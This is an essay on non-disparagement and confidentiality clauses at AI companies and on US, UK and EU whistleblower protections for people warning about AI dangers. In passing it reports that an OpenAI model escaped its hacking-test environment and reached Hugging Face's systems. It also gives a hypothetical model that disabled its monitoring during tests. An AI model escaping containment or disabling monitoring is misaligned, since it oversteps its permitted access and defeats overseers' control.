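The equity papers gave departing employees 60 days to decide, but in two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven. A week is a short time to find an employment lawyer, let alone one who understands an unusual kind of equity. Gizmodo, summarising the leaked files, described a pattern of high-pressure tactics.

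OpenAI could also pressure former employees through its share sales, because its documents gave it broad power to exclude them. Even if a court had stopped OpenAI from cancelling Ruth's units, she might never have been able to sell them.

After Piper's first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Piper then published the separation letter, which Kwon had signed. Business Insider reported that Vox had also published incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman.

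The signature shows that Altman had the chance to know about the company's power over its former employees' equity. It doesn't prove that he did know, since chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2025 court declaration, accusing Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was (Fortune, 2025). Markov could testify at first hand to what Altman told the staff, though perhaps not to what Altman had read. He was also working for Anthropic, a competitor, by then. What Altman knew matters a good deal in judging him, but it didn't change the choice departing employees faced.

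### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have taken away his right to criticise the company. He expected to lose his vested equity as a result. It was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

Suppose he had thought there was only a 50% chance that OpenAI would really cancel his units. His average loss would then be $1 million, but the gamble is worse than that, because losing the first $100,000 of a fortune hurts much less than losing the last. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. On that assumption, a 50% chance of falling from $2.35 million to $350,000 is as bad as losing about $1.4 million for certain. Even a 10% chance is as bad as a certain loss of about $400,000, which is more than everything else the family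 owned.

A threat of this size can therefore work even if the company is unlikely to carry it out. An employee who refused to sign would bear the whole loss himself, while most of the benefit would go to other people, who might learn something from his criticism. It isn't surprising that most people in his position appear to have signed.

Kokotajlo kept his equity. In late May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in its share sales, which eased much of the remaining worry about access to buyers.

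None of this ended anyone's duty of confidentiality. Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had taken on no new obligations when he left, but was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he joined. The change therefore helped people in Ruth's position more than people in Paul's, who would still need confidential test logs to prove their accusation.

### Why secrecy made silence hard to read

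People outside a company often treat former employees' silence as mild evidence that nothing was badly wrong. Because the agreement also barred former employees from mentioning it, outsiders could draw that conclusion mistakenly, not knowing that the employees had promised to stay silent.

Suppose 100 people leave a laboratory and 40 of them have serious criticisms. If all are free to speak, perhaps half of the critics do, so 20 of the 80 people who stay silent, or 25%, have serious criticisms. If instead all 100 have signed a lifelong non-disparagement clause and only two critics speak, 38 of the 98 silent people, or about 39%, have serious criticisms. That is so close to the 40% among everyone who left that one person's silence tells an outsider almost nothing. An outsider who doesn't know about the clause will assume the figure is 25% and be too reassured.

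Adam Scholl and a co-author posted *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* on LessWrong at the end of May 2024. It lists former OpenAI staff and where they worked by then, and estimates that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement. Only a handful had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from it. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company regularly states that it has received no secret government order. If the notice disappears, readers can suspect that an order has arrived, even though the company hasn't said so.

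The same method can work for people. Someone under a secret agreement may be unable to say so, but someone who is free can say "I am under no obligation not to criticise OpenAI." If Ruth says this and then reports nothing bad about her old team, readers can again treat her silence as some evidence that she had nothing bad to report. And if nearly everyone who is free makes such a statement, readers can guess that those who don't are still under an agreement.

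The method's weakness is its assumption that nearly everyone who is free to speak will say so. By the time the list appeared, OpenAI had announced that it was releasing most former staff, so hundreds of the people who had said nothing were probably free to speak. They may not have seen the list, or may have disliked the idea of reporting their legal status to strangers. Some probably worked with OpenAI in their new jobs and didn't want to look hostile. Because silence has so many innocent explanations, it is poor evidence about any one person. The method would work better if departing employees routinely made the statement on their last day and renewed it every year. This routine would also need to begin before a scandal, when making the statement wouldn't suggest a grievance.

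A company can disclose these restrictions more reliably than its former employees. It can publish its standard exit agreement and tell everyone who signed any version that they may disclose its terms. Even if some of the clauses remained in force, outsiders would then know which former employees had agreed to restrictions and could give their silence less weight.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

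Google DeepMind put its lifetime clause in the contracts staff signed when they joined, not in exit papers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work and Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud-computing contract with Israel. She publicly accused Google of complicity in genocide in Gaza. Google has said that the services it provides to Israel aren't meant for secret or especially sensitive military uses.

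Liguori did not work on either contract. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) reports that she worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently and knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in 2023. Inside the company, she wrote to her team about the project and asked to discuss it in a meeting. When a senior manager refused, she shared news articles about it. Much of her case against Google was thus already in the press, so the non-disparagement clause was a bigger obstacle for her than her duty of confidentiality.

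According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the *Washington Post* reported her colleagues' protest on 3 November after examining one contract and interviewing two employees. Nobody has disclosed how many people have signed the lifetime clause. One anonymous employee, whom Wilkins quotes from the *Post*, argued that the public often has no other way to learn about harms from such a fast-changing technology.

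An executive has assured the British staff that Google won't enforce the clause against people who leave, but only new hires' contracts now omit the ban on criticism after employment ends. An engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 and published a critical article after resigning would be breaking a lifelong promise and relying on the executive's assurance. An engineer who joined after the change could resign and publish the same article without breaking any promise to Google. Google's description of the change doesn't make clear whether either engineer could publish it while still employed.

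The staff also want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts, with good reason. Whether a company keeps an assurance can depend on who is running it and how angry they are. A signed release is much harder to take back, as OpenAI must have understood when it wrote to its former employees individually. How far the law would let Google enforce the clause is a separate question, which most of the staff can't judge.

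### What Anthropic, xAI and Meta have used

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

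McCandlish said some of the earlier agreements were unclear about whether signatories could reveal them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his had explicitly barred him from doing so, and that the company had since released him from it. Anthropic had therefore also required at least one person to keep an agreement secret, though without threatening equity as OpenAI had.

In October 2024, Anthropic put a version of the promise into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out safety rules for its own models. The company promised that non-disparagement terms would not stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it or from disclosing that the terms existed. This is more useful than a general statement of openness because Ruth can tell fairly precisely what she may say. But people could still disagree about what counts as a safety concern.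 A warning that a model can help make weapons plainly does, while an objection to a military contract, like Liguori's, may or may not, and the company could have a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

xAI appears to have made no comparable public statement about what its researchers sign when they leave. Until it does, outsiders should read very little into the silence of its former staff.

Meta has used arbitration, a private procedure in which someone other than a judge decides a contract dispute, to enforce a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was not an AI researcher, worked on global public policy at Facebook until the company fired her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement that contained the clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir highly critical of Meta's leaders. Within days, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book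 and to make no more disparaging statements. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but the order was based on the severance agreement, so the arbitrator did not need to decide whether the book was true.

Meta had not used the clause for more than seven years, though that would have been poor evidence that the company had lost interest in enforcing it. The order didn't stop the publisher, which had signed nothing with Meta, and the book became a bestseller, probably helped by the attempt to suppress it. But Wynn-Williams could not go on a book tour or answer Meta's criticisms in an interview without risking a penalty. In September 2025 the British politician Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Press reports later traced the figure to her severance agreement and said she had not yet had to pay anything under it.

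The same thing might not happen to an essay on AI risk. Wynn-Williams wrote about named executives, and companies are most likely to fight that kind of criticism. But Paul's position is closer to hers than Ruth's is, because he has to name his laboratory.

### The companies' reasons

OpenAI's leaders hardly defended their exit terms once these became public. Google has pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns and said it has always encouraged open dialogue, but neither explains why it wanted a lifetime ban. It gave more justification for a different restriction, the noncompete agreement, which temporarily stops departing employees from joining a rival. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports the company's reply that its employment contracts are in line with the market. If a term is common, that is some evidence that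 businesses find it useful, but little evidence that they should have it.

Non-disparagement clauses are easier to defend when they help settle a dispute that both sides want to end. Suppose Paul's laboratory dismisses him, he threatens to sue, and they settle for a year's pay. The laboratory doesn't want to pay him and then have him attack it in a newspaper, especially as it may be unable to respond properly without discussing his work record or other people's private complaints. Paul may want a mutual clause, which also restricts what the laboratory says about him, because a manager who tells other employers that he was impossible to work with could end his career.

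Another argument for these contracts is that people speak more frankly in meetings if they don't expect a colleague to mock them in public later. This has some weight, especially for safety teams, who need to be able to propose bad ideas and admit mistakes. But a rule against publishing private conversations would meet most of that need without stopping anyone from saying the company is careless.

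These reasons support a narrow clause that the employee negotiates in return for new money, with terms that are not secret and an exception for dangers to the public. OpenAI's clause had none of these features. It offered people equity they had already earned in exchange for lifelong silence, which is why the Californian employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

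DeepMind's clause is harder to judge. Its staff got a well-paid job in return for signing, but they signed before they had seen anything they might want to criticise. Wynn-Williams knew what she had witnessed at Facebook when she took her severance, whereas an engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 promised not to criticise military contracts Google would sign in 2026, which the engineer could not have foreseen.

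### Whether a clause deters people if nobody enforces it

Liguori spoke out while her contract still forbade it, before she knew that Google would not enforce the clause. In her interview in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she distinguished the boundaries people perceive from the real ones and encouraged others to speak. On this view, the clause keeps employees quiet mainly because they wrongly expect the company to enforce it.

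She is right that a bluff can fail, but her account also shows why it often works. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". Dismissal matters very little to someone who is leaving anyway, whereas a lawsuit from a company worth around $3.5 trillion could go on for years and cost a former employee a fortune in legal fees, even if the employee won.

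OpenAI says it never took back anybody's vested equity, but that doesn't show its threat to do so was harmless. Hundreds of people may have signed the agreement restricting what they could say, and only a few publicly refused. If nearly everyone complied, the company would seldom have had reason to carry out the threat.

Research on noncompetes also suggests that unenforceable contracts can deter people. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by J.J. Prescott, Norman Bishara and Evan Starr, used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Even in states whose courts do not enforce noncompetes, workers who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor, and they frequently gave the noncompete as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Their beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit helped predict whether they gave that reason. These are survey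 results, so workers who sign noncompetes may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they move, and turning down a job is different from withholding a public warning. Still, many of these workers seem to have obeyed the contract despite having a strong financial reason to find out whether it could stop them, and someone considering a critical essay has less to gain by finding out.

The threat of a lawsuit probably deters moderate criticism more than grave warnings. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that her old laboratory will sue her, and that defending herself would cost £300,000. Her expected cost is £3,000, plus a good deal of worry. She will probably accept that if she thinks the laboratory is endangering millions of people. But she may also know that a published safety result was slightly weaker than the company made it sound, or that a team was overworked. Few people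 would risk a lawsuit to report those things, though a regulator or another scientist would find them useful. A clause that silences moderate critics but not the angriest ones gives the public a less accurate picture of the company, and may not even improve the company's reputation.

Liguori's defiance drew attention to her warning, but it also led colleagues to read contracts that some of them had presumably forgotten. The news may therefore have frightened some employees who had never thought about the restrictions, though Google's assurance should then have calmed many of them. Nobody has measured the net effect. The anonymity of the staff who spoke to the *Post* doesn't settle the question, because current Google employees have other reasons to be careful.

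The assurance lowers the risk to people who leave, but it would be more useful in writing, with a stated scope. If Google doesn't intend to use the clause against former employees, it would lose almost nothing by sending each of them a one-page release, which Ruth could show to a lawyer, publisher or spouse.

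## What the law protects a former employee in saying

A former employee can ignore a contract clause that the law has made void. But whistleblower laws override contracts mostly to protect reports to the authorities that somebody has broken the law. A warning about the AI field is usually a public statement about lawful work, so most of these laws don't cover it.

Ruth can still publish her essay unless she signed a non-disparagement clause. If she did, the U.S. First Amendment is little help to her, because it restrains the government and doesn't generally release people from promises to a private company.

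Paul needs more from the law, since he wants to reveal confidential facts. A whistleblower law can forbid his employer to retaliate against him and stop it from suing him for breaking a contract or revealing a trade secret. Most statutes focus on retaliation, especially dismissal, which can't happen to someone who has already resigned. The company could still retaliate by warning other laboratories not to hire him or by excluding him from a share sale. For most people who have left, though, a lawsuit is probably the bigger worry.

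The United States has no general federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that one federal statute protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private employees rely on separate statutes about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud on shareholders. An OpenAI model recently broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

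| | Former employees? | Subjects | Recipients | Effect on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Yes, any individual | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC staff | Companies may not use agreements to impede these reports |
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (US) | Yes, any individual | Suspected breaches of any law | Officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Blocks trade-secret claims; does not mention contract claims |
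| SB 53 (California) | Not mentioned | Breaches of the act; for some staff, catastrophic risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Bans contracts that prevent these reports |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, proposed) | Yes | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Nobody can sign away the rights it gives |
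| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Yes | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health and safety, and some others | Employer, lawyers, listed regulators; the public under strict conditions | Voids terms that prevent protected disclosures |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Yes | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, now including the AI Act | Employer, authorities; the public under strict conditions | Nobody can sign away the rights it gives |

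### Securities law and trade secrets

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and other investments in the United States. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from hindering a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any reward for informing the SEC.

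In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the agreements banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, and required staff to waive whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit papers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

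If the allegations were accurate, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it had never sued anybody. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a company can break the rule even if its agreement never stopped a particular employee from reporting. This makes the rule unusually well suited to clauses that frighten people but are never tested in court.

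But the rule protects only conversations with the SEC about securities. It would not have freed Daniel Kokotajlo to criticise OpenAI on LessWrong. Paul could use it if his laboratory had told investors that it tests every model for biological weapons risks, since the skipped test might then show that the laboratory had misled them. The SEC could fine the laboratory for that, but it could not stop the laboratory from selling the model.

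If an AI company listed on the stock market, its staff would gain protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. In October 2026 three members of the House introduced a similar bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at a current or former workplace that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission acts against deceptive advertising, so the bill might protect someone who discloses that an AI laboratory falsely told customers it had run a test.

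Paul's test logs may be trade secrets. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code has protected people from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects people who include trade secrets in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret statute.

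The immunity applies to trade-secret claims, but the section doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, though courts are often reluctant to let a company punish somebody for confidentially reporting a crime. The immunity also covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. If Ruth gave secret test results to an official to show that a model was lawful but dangerous, she might have no immunity.

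### California's SB 53

Before 2026, a laboratory that ignored its own safety policy might have broken no law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a company that departs from its published plan is breaking state law, and that California already protects any employee who reports a breach of law to the government.

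If Paul's laboratory is large enough and promised the biological weapons test in its published plan, he can report a violation of SB 53, not just a broken promise. In January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both of the act's thresholds, for revenue and computing power, but the number of such companies has presumably grown since.

Ruth gains much less, because only a "covered employee" may rely on the act to report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm caused by the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). LawAI suggests that a broad reading might cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would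 cover only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. Paul, who wrote the biological weapons test, is almost certainly covered, but Ruth probably isn't if she spent her time making training cheaper.

The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Ruth fears something far worse than 50 deaths, and the act's list includes loss of control. But the danger must also be "specific" and come from a particular developer's activities, while her forecast is about the whole field.

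The threshold is a bigger obstacle for someone worried about a smaller harm. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The single-incident rule also oddly excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people one at a time by giving each of them bad medical advice.

An earlier version of the act was meant to protect both employees and contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an article in the San Francisco Public Press, traces how late amendments narrowed those protections. It also reports that legislators cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped outside audits. The bill's sponsor later said he couldn't recall key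 details of the last-minute changes.

"Illusion" is about right for a contractor who finds a lawful but frightening flaw in a model, though it is too harsh for someone like Paul. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* stresses that every employee may report misleading statements about catastrophic risks or other breaches of the act, and few American workers have had a comparable right to report a company's failure to follow its own safety plan.

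The act's operative text, which FindLaw reproduces, requires only "reasonable cause to believe", a test that LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers. Luskin (2025) described a stricter test in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, arguing that employees would have to prove that a risk is foreseeable and material, which takes more than an honest concern. Luskin's doubts about remedies are better founded. The act provides for legal fees and temporary court orders against retaliation, but it doesn't spell out back pay or damages. LawAI adds that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is very little for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. The whistleblower's own lawsuit is a more serious threat, partly because of its rules of proof. Once Paul shows that his report contributed to the way the laboratory treated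 him, the laboratory must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Neither Paul nor Ruth can be sure that California's SB 53 covers former employees, since its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention them. The act forbids a developer to enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting, which might help someone who signed such a contract while employed. But a court would have to decide that, so Paul, like anyone else planning to leave, would be safer reporting before resigning.

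### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties, would remove that doubt by defining the people it protects as current and former employees and independent contractors.

Under the bill, a whistleblower could report an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill is more ambitious than most whistleblower laws because it covers such failures even when nobody has broken the law. It would also protect a whistleblower who turned out to be wrong, as long as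 the belief was reasonable.

The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. It also protects people who testify or help in an investigation. Employers could not dismiss, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for any of these acts, or discriminate against them in the terms of "employment or post-employment". The word "post-employment" matters to someone who has resigned, because it might stop a company from excluding them from a share sale.

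Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the person could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill sets deadlines of several years for going to court, but the procedure for the first complaint comes from an aviation law that allows only 90 days to file. A former employee who relied on the longer deadlines might miss the 90-day one.

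A successful claimant would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. The first two don't help someone who left voluntarily, has no lost pay to recover and doesn't want the job. Ruth or Paul would have to rely on damages and on a clause that allows "any other appropriate remedy".

The final clause prevents any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving these rights, and stops employers from forcing claims into private arbitration. So a company could not use an NDA to punish Paul for a report that the bill protects, but it could still hold Ruth to a promise not to criticise the company in a newspaper.

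The bill was not law on 8 December 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the Senate version as still in committee, and AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* records no action on the House version after its introduction. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one AI bill that had become law by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

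The proposal's best chance was as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Sayidali and colleagues reported that in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to that bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement does not mention the amendment, and Congress still had to vote on the text. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. If Congress passes none of these before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Grassley's bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

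#### The case for the bill and the case for widening it

Supporters argue that insiders see dangers before anyone else but that fear keeps them quiet. In a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public and national security. More than 20 public interest groups made a similar case to Congress in June 2025, citing retaliation and NDAs, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Sayidali and colleagues add that Congress usually writes such laws after a disaster but could act beforehand with AI. It passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the energy company Enron collapsed, and further protections after the 2008 financial crisis.

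The most detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Gitau and colleagues work for groups that campaign for AI whistleblowers, and three of them also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two pieces are not independent. Their best point is that the words "appropriately respond" give a whistleblower more to prove. Suppose Paul's laboratory answers his warning by adding a filter that any determined user can get around. If he reports the danger and the laboratory retaliates, he has to show both that the danger was real and that the filter was an inadequate response. The laboratory can argue that it did respond, so his report was never protected. The law for government employees requires them to show only the danger, and copying it would solve the problem.

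They also point out that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, although the states have written most of the rules on AI. On that reading, a report that a laboratory had broken SB 53 would be protected only if it also revealed a substantial and specific danger. The bill omits outside testers too. A researcher at an independent organisation who tests a laboratory's model before release may see that the laboratory misreported the results, but is neither the laboratory's employee nor its contractor.

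Another problem is that the bill doubles "back pay" but doesn't mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44 to 57% of Anthropic engineers' pay. They think a whistleblower could probably recover vested equity that a company took away, but the law on unvested equity is unsettled. They would also protect foreign workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

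The bill doesn't protect public disclosure at all, which is its most important gap for people who want to warn the public. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They concede that this would be new in the United States. Their proposal would help Paul if a regulator ignored his report, but it would help Ruth less because she has no specific danger to report through official channels.

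They would also forbid companies to use contracts that discourage protected reports, following the SEC's rule. The current bill helps whistleblowers only after the company retaliates, but many employees never report because they believe the contract they signed forbids it. This seems the easiest of these proposals to accept, since it would barely burden an honest company.

#### Objections from employers

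Opponents of California's SB 53 included two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both groups opposed the whole bill, not just its protection for whistleblowers.

One objection to the federal bill is that it defines AI so broadly that it reaches far beyond the laboratories. The definition excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, but it covers most other systems that learn from data, and the bill applies to almost any employer. A supermarket that built its own staff-scheduling software could therefore face a federal claim over it. A law aimed at catastrophic danger could easily have covered fewer companies.

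A laboratory might also complain that safety staff routinely disagree about danger as part of their job. If Ruth tells her manager every month that the next model is too risky, the manager may hesitate to dismiss her for poor work, because she could say that her warnings were the real reason and the rules of proof would make that claim hard to defeat. This is a real problem, but the word "specific" limits it, and a laboratory that keeps decent records of poor work can use them in its defence.

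The worry about leaked secrets, which Bullock and Arnold shared, is more serious. The bill allows reports to any member of Congress, and the Constitution largely protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a member could read a laboratory's training method aloud. But the bill protects only "lawful" acts and would not cover a leak to a competitor. Requiring Congress to keep technical material confidential would address most of the remaining risk.

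### Britain and the European Union

British law protects Ruth and Paul better than American law does, at least on paper. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The section covers contracts people sign when they join and settlements they sign when they leave. The act's definition of a worker includes people whose employment has ended, and tribunals have accepted that a disclosure made after leaving can qualify for protection.

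The law protects a disclosure only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several things, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a situation in which somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The worker must also disclose it to the right person. The conditions are easiest to meet when that person is the employer. A worker who reports to a listed regulator, or to a member of Parliament about a matter within a listed regulator's remit, must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true.

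The conditions for protection are still stricter when a worker goes to a newspaper. The worker must believe that the allegation is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. Normally the worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal must also find that going public was reasonable in all the circumstances. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", the worker doesn't have to report it to the employer or a regulator first, but must still act reasonably.

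Suppose Ruth worked in London and believes that her laboratory's next model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. In Kraus v Penna, a case about breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. Even on that reading, a 10% risk could still qualify, because the act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, and a person can be in danger without being likely to die. Someone who lives beside a dam with a 10% chance of bursting is certainly in danger. Ruth's main difficulty is that tribunals expect a disclosure to contain specific facts. "The model disabled its monitoring in three of our tests" would probably qualify, while "superhuman AI will probably kill us" would not.

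The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind is therefore already void to the extent that it would stop an engineer from making a protected disclosure. But section 43J doesn't cover other criticism, and an engineer can't be sure beforehand whether a tribunal would think a particular article reasonable. Sofia Liguori's accusation against Google concerned serious crimes abroad, which the act can cover, and she had raised it inside the company first. A tribunal would still have to decide whether she reasonably believed the allegation was substantially true.

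The British government announced new limits on NDAs in November 2026, but they will not help people who warn about AI. From January, victims of crime may speak to anybody, including the media, even if they signed an NDA, according to *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Confidentiality terms in new agreements between workers and employers will also be void when a worker experiences or sees harassment. *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (Moran, 2026) argued that the law should protect everyone, and the government promised plans for freelancers next year. *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026) reported that the regulator of English solicitors had repeated its position against improper NDAs.

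These changes show that a government can cancel a whole category of gagging clauses. It could do the same for clauses that prevent warnings about danger to the public, but it would have to define what people may disclose more carefully. People can usually describe harassment without revealing how a product works, but someone warning about a dangerous model may have to explain how it works.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers former workers, contractors, shareholders and volunteers. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, public health and data protection. The AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules, and this took full effect in August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so Paul's skipped test might well be a breach if the laboratory released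 the model in Europe.

The directive also allows a whistleblower to go public after reporting to the authorities, either directly or after trying the employer, if nobody takes appropriate action within a set time, usually three months and sometimes six. Whistleblowers may publish immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so when a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

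Someone who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No American law offers this much protection. But the directive protects only people who report a breach, so warning about a lawful danger is not covered. It also takes effect through the laws of the member states, and a researcher in California with a Californian contract could not count on an American court to apply it.

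### Three statements under these laws

Suppose that Ruth, Paul and a colleague called Omar all leave the same laboratory and speak out within a week of each other.

Ruth publishes an essay arguing that companies are building machines they won't be able to control. Neither the American laws nor the EU directive protects it, because she is addressing the public and reporting no offence. In Britain, the essay probably contains too few specific facts to be a protected disclosure. Her freedom to speak therefore depends almost entirely on her contract. She needs no legal protection if she signed nothing that forbids criticism, but has little if she promised never to disparage the laboratory.

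Paul reports that the laboratory skipped the biological weapons test in March. If he tells California's Attorney General before he leaves, state law protects him, and he can confidentially hand over the relevant pages of the test logs without liability under trade-secret law. If he first reports it after leaving, he probably keeps the trade-secret immunity but can't be sure that SB 53 covers him. If he takes the story to a newspaper instead, he loses nearly all his American protection, and he should be able to prove it true in case the laboratory sues for defamation. In London, the law would protect him in going to the newspaper if the laboratory had already ignored his complaint and a tribunal thought publication reasonable. In an EU country, he would normally have to try the authorities first, unless the danger was imminent.

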